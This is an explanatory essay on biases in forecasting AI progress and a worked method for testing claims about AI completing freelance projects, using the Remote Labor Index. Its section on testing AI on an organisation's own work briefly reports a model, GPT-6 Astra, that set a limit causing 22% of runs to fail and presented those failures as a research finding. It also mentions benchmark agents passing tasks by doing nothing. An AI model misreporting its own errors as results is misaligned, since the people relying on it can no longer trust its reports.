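The best-established bias is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people short exponential series and asked them to predict a later value without calculating. Nine in ten answered with less than half the correct figure.

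Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the answers with a simple model:

estimate = last value × (α × e^(βb))^n

Here b is the true growth rate, n is the number of periods ahead, α is a constant close to 1, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. Typically, β was about 0.20 when people saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

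An index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years is multiplying by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, it will reach roughly 22,000 after another five years. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 expects it to multiply by only e^0.2, or 1.22, each year, and so predicts 148 × 1.22⁵, or about 400.

Having more data doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. People seem to misjudge the growth factor at the start and then apply the same wrong factor consistently. They even misremember growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed almost a straight line,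 too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

The way a series is presented greatly affects how well people predict it. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series instead of rising ones, with 30 seconds for each problem. Among those who predicted a value, the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students were right. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people underestimated growth most on graphs with an ordinary scale and came much closer on graphs with a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

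### Does this bias explain the AI forecasts?

The 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a rough test. In April the best published horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The expert panel, superforecasters and the public predicted the figure for the end of the year, and also when it would reach eight hours. Comparing each answer with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives the share of the growth rate that each group used, which corresponds to β if α is 1. (For the eight-hour question, the calculation takes the middle of the year that each group named.)

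| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Share of growth rate used | Year of eight-hour horizon | Share of growth rate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 94% | 2028 | 59% |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 91% | 2030 | 31% |
| Public | 3 hours | 77% | 2037 | 12% |

Over eight months, even the public came far closer to the trend than the people in the 1975 experiments did. That isn't surprising, because forecasters can calculate, and METR usually draws its graph on a logarithmic scale. Over longer periods, the shares fall to levels like those in the laboratory.

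The laboratory model doesn't explain this pattern well. If β were constant, the experts would have used the same share of the growth rate for both questions. A belief that progress would soon slow fits their answers better, and many respectable arguments supported that belief. Growth bias may still explain part of the public's forecast of 2037, but it is a less convincing explanation of the experts' errors than its fame suggests.

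### Low scores that look like no progress

A related mistake is to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as negligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and many people concluded that meaningful progress would take years.

Low scores can hide a lot of improvement when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). If it improves to 95% per step, it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks sees almost no progress for a long while and then a sudden jump.

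A score of zero says little about how close a model is to being able to do a task. On a test of 100 problems, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving each one will score zero about nine times in ten, and a model with a 0.5% chance will still score zero about 60% of the time. Both results look like proof that AI can't do the task.

### Moravec's paradox

People also judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for them. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that this is often backwards. Discover Magazine's *The 4 Fallacies of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the paradox: computers can play chess and do well on intelligence tests relatively easily, though people find both difficult, but machines have trouble climbing stairs and avoiding obstacles, which people do easily. Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving have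 evolved over about a billion years, so people don't notice how much work they do.

The paradox helps to explain errors in both directions. It may explain why forecasters in 2013 thought mathematicians much safer from automation than truck drivers, and why the companies developing self-driving cars expected to finish within a few years. METR's estimates are also consistent with the paradox, since the horizon for making coffee was far shorter than the horizons for software.

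Moravec's paradox is less reliable for predicting what comes next. Discover's summary lists translation among the things that are easy for computers and chatting among those that are hard. But translation took about seventy years, and chatting was one of the first things that language models did well. The amount of training data and whether software can check the result probably explain recent progress better than evolution does.

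Moravec's paradox can also lead people to conclude that machines will never do certain physical tasks. A school that tells its pupils that robots will never clean a hotel room or repair a roof is generalising from the robots people have seen so far, as Turing's critics did from the machines of 1950.

### Biases towards expecting too much

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that AI researchers tend to overestimate their progress because of four fallacies. One, which Moravec's paradox explains, is that researchers forget how complex "easy" human abilities are. Some of the other three have held up better than others.

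Mitchell discussed the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison suits IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could do little besides play chess. It suits language models poorly, because developers trained them to predict text and they went on to outperform dedicated translation engines and solve open problems in mathematics.

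Another fallacy comes from naming tests after general abilities. Researchers call a test "question answering" or "reading comprehension", and when machines outscore people on it, the press reports that machines answer questions or read better than people, though they have only done better on that test. This criticism still applies to tests such as the customer-service benchmark on which an agent could pass many airline tasks by doing nothing.

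The last fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and needs no body. Slow progress in robotics partly supports her. But systems without bodies have since done work in mathematics and programming that most forecasters considered far off, so they are more capable than her argument implied.

Forecasters can also be tempted to assume that growth must continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises writers, including the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who infer from the rapid growth of computing hardware that all technology grows exponentially and will keep doing so. It also suggests that the expert surveys used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom may have included too many people who already expected runaway progress. The measured trends for AI have so far held or sped up, which justifies extrapolating them for a year or two but is not evidence that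 they can't stop.

Individual users sometimes trust AI too little and sometimes too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which people became especially reluctant to rely on a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. It also cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Someone who sees a chatbot make an absurd mistake may therefore dismiss it, while a colleague who misses the mistake may trust it too much.

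### Famous failures

Books and articles about bad predictions make claims that machines will never do a task look less reliable than they are. Suppose people make 100 such claims and machines disprove 20 within fifty years. The other 80 stay open, since nothing can confirm them. A list of settled claims therefore contains only the 20 wrong ones. Writers also remember the most embarrassing examples, so Bar-Hillel's proof is better known than many dull but accurate statements that some program of the 1960s would not work.

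Lists of questions fixed in advance avoid this problem, and forecasters look more accurate when judged on them. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the general pace of progress, which does not suggest a general bias against machines. The forecasts in the 2022 survey look much worse, but ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones that arrived early, so the errors were not independent. They are better evidence that respondents failed to foresee one large advance than that they misjudged nine separate tasks.

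A reasonable reading of the data can also produce a wrong forecast. Ge and colleagues, for example, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements. They did this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own. Someone who relied on the curve when the paper came out in February 2026 would have been wrong, but not because of pride, fear or poor arithmetic. Establishing a bias requires many forecasts that miss in the same direction for separate reasons, and there are few such sets of forecasts about AI so far.

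### When "never" is about trust

Some people say that a machine will never be a judge or a nurse without predicting how well it would perform. They may mean that nobody should give it the power to send a person to prison, or that a patient wants comfort from someone who understands pain. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, found that people's fear of AI in an occupation depends on the mismatch between the psychological traits they think the occupation needs and those they think AI could have. If people think AI lacks sincerity, for example, higher test scores do little to reduce that mismatch.

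Some people conclude that machines will never do a task because they think a human must be trusted with it and answer for the result. Evidence about capability can't refute this claim, which may be right even if the machine outperforms every human judge. It can still fail as a forecast, because people's ideas about trust and responsibility change. For example, doctors and insurers had good reason to want a human to answer for every diagnosis. Then the maker of an eye-screening program agreed to pay for damage caused by its errors, and clinics began using it without a specialist reading each image.

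## How to test a claim about what AI will not do

An organisation can test a claim that AI will never do a task without knowing whether the claim comes from pride, fear or good judgement. Suppose a marketing agency buys about 200 freelance projects a year, from logos to product animations. In December 2026 it is about to sign a three-year contract with a supplier of freelancers, partly because its managers believe that "AI will never complete paid freelance projects to a professional's standard".

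### Turn the claim into a dated question

Read literally, the claim was already false. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had completed 2.5% of its 240 projects to that standard, which is six projects. The managers presumably mean that AI won't complete enough projects to matter, so they have to say how many would matter, and by when. The date should come from the decision. If the contract lets the agency leave at the start of 2028, a suitable question is:

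"By 31 December 2027, will the Remote Labor Index list an AI agent whose work human evaluators judged at least as good as the professional's on 80% of the original projects?"

The words "human" and "original" matter because the organisers could change either the judges or the projects. The rule should also name someone to settle disputes who has no stake in the contract, and specify what happens if the index closes. People who forecast OpenAI's risk level for persuasion never got an answer, because the company dropped the category.

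The agency needs a second question about its own work: "In December 2027, will an AI agent working alone produce acceptable results on at least 40 of 50 projects drawn at random from our past year?" This question is closer to what the managers care about, but only the first has a history to extrapolate from.

### Test current systems on the organisation's own work

A system can do well on a public benchmark and still fail at a particular company's work. Epoch AI tested AI models on its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not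 return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

The exercise also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. A later round included Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

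The agency can copy this with 50 finished projects. It should draw them at random, because a sceptic will otherwise pick the hard ones and an enthusiast the easy ones. The people who normally accept freelance work should judge the AI's results alongside the originals without knowing which is which.

Evaluators should ask whether they would have accepted the work, not just whether it satisfies a checklist. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that work could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of a professional standard, especially in design.

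An AI judge would save time but distort the result. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge's success rate for GPT-5.5 was then 17.9%, when human evaluators had found 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture made by an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to see that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

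The test should also give the AI a fair chance. The center lets agents work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticises each result until it accepts the work or the money runs out. At the center's highest budget of $150 per project, testing 50 projects would cost the agency at most $7,500, plus its reviewers' time.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 10 of the 50 projects. With a sample this small, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The agency should keep the projects private and repeat the test every few months to build its own series of results.

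### Find the nearest measured series

The nearest series for freelance work is the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work passes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators decide each case by majority vote, and agreement between evaluators is 94.4%.

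METR's time horizon has a longer history, but it is a poor fit here because the time a freelance project takes a person does little to predict whether AI can do it. The center found that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer for people, and if anything rises slightly. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does fairly quickly.

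### Extrapolate from two points

The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The center announced that the score was doubling every three months, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. At that pace, the score would pass 100% in early March 2027, but as the article points out, a percentage can't go above 100.

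The log-odds scale applied earlier to FrontierMath, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), avoids this problem. For 2.5%, L is ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66. For 41.3%, it is ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35. L therefore rose by about 3.3 in slightly more than a year, or 0.27 a month. A score of 80% corresponds to L = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, which is 1.74 above the November figure. If L kept rising at that rate, the best agent would reach 80% in about six and a half months, in late May 2027.

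Some evidence suggests that the logit is a sensible scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on its harder successor. A gain of 1 on the old test went with a gain of 0.98 on the new one when scores were measured in logits, and with a gain of 1.31 when they were measured in percentage points. Six models is a very small sample, though, and Costa warns that other scales may fit bounded scores equally well.

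### Look at what lies between the points

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether the line is right. The scores in between are more informative.

| When | Agent | Automation rate | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, previous best | 4.2% | −3.13 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, new best | 15.8% | −1.67 |
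| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, second place | 21.3% | −1.31 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, first place | 41.3% | −0.35 |

Even the July figure changed a little. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave it as 16.1%, the rate on the 218 projects evaluated by then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a worst case of 14.6%, the rate if the other 22 projects all failed.

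The starting point is the weakest part of the calculation. A seventh successful project at launch would have raised L by 0.16, whereas one more success in November would have raised it by only 0.02. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 5%. If we allow for chance in both the launch and November results, the 80% date could fall anywhere between mid-April and early August 2027, even if the trend is perfectly steady.

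The method changed as well. At launch, the organisers allowed each agent up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run. The organisers had also added the critic agent and many of the professional programs. The projects stayed the same, so better models and better test conditions both contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Running one of the 2025 models under the new conditions would help to separate the two effects, but Costa's estimates suggest that a precise comparison would take many more models. To detect a 10% difference between two versions of a test, researchers would need to score roughly 23 to 31 models on both.

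The new conditions don't explain everything, because L rose faster after July than before. But that acceleration depends entirely on Fable 5.2. Without Fable 5.2, the November record would have been 21.3%.

### Use two rates and give a range

A forecaster who can't tell which part of the past trend will continue should calculate a fast case and a slow one. Here the fast case continues the pace from July to November. The slow case leaves out Fable 5.2, as if its score were a fluke, and continues the remaining trend from 21.3%.

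| Case | Rise in L per month | Reaches 80% | Score at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.32 | Late April 2027 | 98% |
| Slow | 0.19 | January 2028 | 79% |

The slow case is deliberately harsh, since Fable 5.2 exists and human evaluators judged its work. But a gentler assumption gives almost the same date. If progress continues from 41.3% at half the pace of the past year, the score reaches 80% in early December 2027. The agency's deadline is therefore near the slow end of the range, and "yes" is more likely than "no".

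Both cases assume that the score can approach 100%, but it may level off below that. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably not match the first one every time, and some projects may need abilities that improve much more slowly than the rest. If a quarter of the projects are like that, the score will never reach 80%, whatever the earlier trend.

### Ask how the measure differs from the work

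The best agent's score of 41.3% means it still fails on 141 of the 240 projects. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects are those with many files that have to agree with each other, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and that programming projects also often fail. AI does best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data. That list matches Scale Labs' description from the launch, when there were only a handful of successes, so the agency should trust its own test more than this list.

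None of the three Fable 5 projects that the center displayed in July would have satisfied a client. One was a ring design that looked good until somebody examined the prongs and found problems with them.

The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, physical work, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not mean AI could replace a digital profession entirely, because the index's projects are clearly defined and self-contained. If half of the agency's projects change direction after the first draft, the index measures only the easier part of those projects.

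OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. The index uses a fixed set of past projects, so AI could complete most of them while clients start paying freelancers for other kinds of work.

The agency can roughly correct for these differences by using its own test. The 10 successes out of 50 put L at −1.39, about 1.0 below the index. If the agency's projects follow the same two rates, AI will reach an 80% success rate on them sometime between September 2027 and March 2028. The second question is therefore much harder to forecast than the first.

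### Start from a base rate

Before anyone gives a probability, the agency should check how often comparable forecasts have come true. To reach 80% by the end of 2027, L has to rise by 1.74 in just under 14 months, or about 1.5 a year. Four of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025 provide a comparison.

| Benchmark | Change during 2025 | Rise in L |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (or 24%) to 40.7% | 3.5 (or 0.8) |
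| Cybench | 35% to 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% to 72.6% | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (or 71.7%) to 80.9% | 1.2 (or 0.5) |

Scores on two of the four benchmarks rose fast enough, one did not, and the result for FrontierMath depends on whether the year starts before or after OpenAI announced o3's score. That suggests a probability somewhat above one half. But four cases are a small sample, and the survey's organisers probably chose benchmarks on which they expected scores to rise.

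Teaching people to think this way seems to help modestly. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 would score about 0.18 or 0.19. The training covered base rates along with other topics, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from base rates.

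### Collect probabilities separately and take the median

Five people at the agency should now write down their probabilities and reasons before discussing them, because people tend to follow whoever speaks first. If they answer 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the median is 70%, and it would still be 70% if the most sceptical person had said 0%.

The evidence for taking the median is stronger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, it improved accuracy by roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats five out of six others. Trend extrapolation did about as well, so the agency should record and score its slow and fast cases alongside the human answers.

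How much a group helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five people's forecast errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the error in their average forecast is 20% of one person's. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 68%, and even a thousand people could not bring it below 60%. Five designers who read the same newsletter therefore add little to each other's forecasts. A group with a designer, an accountant, a freelancer and someone who uses AI agents every day would probably do better.

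### Name the result that would change the plan

A forecast is useful only if some result would change what the agency does. If the agency would sign the same contract whether the forecast probability was 10% or 90%, it does not need the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners watch for concrete events that would signal a need to revise their assumptions. For example, if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, anyone who assumed slow progress should reconsider. They also advise matching the evidence to the decision, so that planners base security measures on what AI can do but wait for visible effects on jobs and productivity before making workforce changes.

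For the agency, a trigger might be a human-judged score of at least 60% on the index by 31 March 2027. The fast case gives about 76% by then, and the slow case gives no new record at all, so the result would help to tell them apart. Suppose the managers think a score of 60% by March has a 70% chance if the answer to the main question will be yes, and a 15% chance if it will be no. Starting from their median of 70%, Bayes' rule gives

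0.70 × 0.70 / (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 0.92

If the score stays below 60%, the same calculation gives 45%. At 92% the agency might use its right to leave the contract, and at 45% it might wait for its own next test. Committing to these responses in December makes it harder for the managers to explain away the result in April.

The response should also depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. The agency can ask for a one-year contract instead of a three-year one now, since it risks losing only a discount. It should drop its best freelancers only after the AI has succeeded on the agency's own projects, because the freelancers may not come back.

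### Score the forecast and tell people the result

When the question resolves, the agency should calculate each person's Brier score from the original wording and probabilities, then review the reasons they gave. Someone who said 40% because clients keep changing their minds may have misjudged the index even though that reason holds for the agency's own work.

Feedback of this kind can work quickly. In a study Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980, people answered sets of 200 general-knowledge questions and then saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Most of those who were badly calibrated at first improved, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round. But the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question, and one question a year about AI provides far less practice than 200 in a sitting. To get more practice, the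 agency can add short-term questions, such as the top score at the end of each quarter or the result of its next internal test.

### Where the procedure breaks down

Much work, such as calming an angry client or negotiating with a union, has no public series of test results. An organisation can then only repeat its own test, which will give it at most two results in the first few months. If every attempt fails, reviewers can still compare two failed attempts and say which came closer. Mazeika and colleagues did this across the index and found that newer models were improving while success rates were still near zero. Such comparisons show that systems are improving, but they don't show when systems will be good enough to do the work.

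A new method can also break the trend, as o3 did on FrontierMath. The jump from 21.3% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index may be a similar break, or one unusually good result. The agency should recalculate from the latest results and widen its range if a score exceeds 76% by the end of March, which would be faster than its fast case, or if there is no new record by mid-April, which would be slower than its slow case. Todd averaged the old trend with the new one, and as a result underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026.

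Better forecasting by one organisation can't make up for poor measurements. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, continuous tracking of what current models can do, and independent checks of influential forecasting models. They write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that yearly assessments may be too slow if progress is rapid. They want monitoring that combines several imperfect signals and can detect sudden breaks.

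The Remote Labor Index is partly protected against gaming because its organisers keep 230 of the 240 projects private. But Anthropic now lists the index among the benchmarks on its product page, so developers have a commercial reason to train for this kind of project. If they do, scores could rise faster than AI's usefulness to the agency, which could detect the difference only by testing AI on its own 50 projects.
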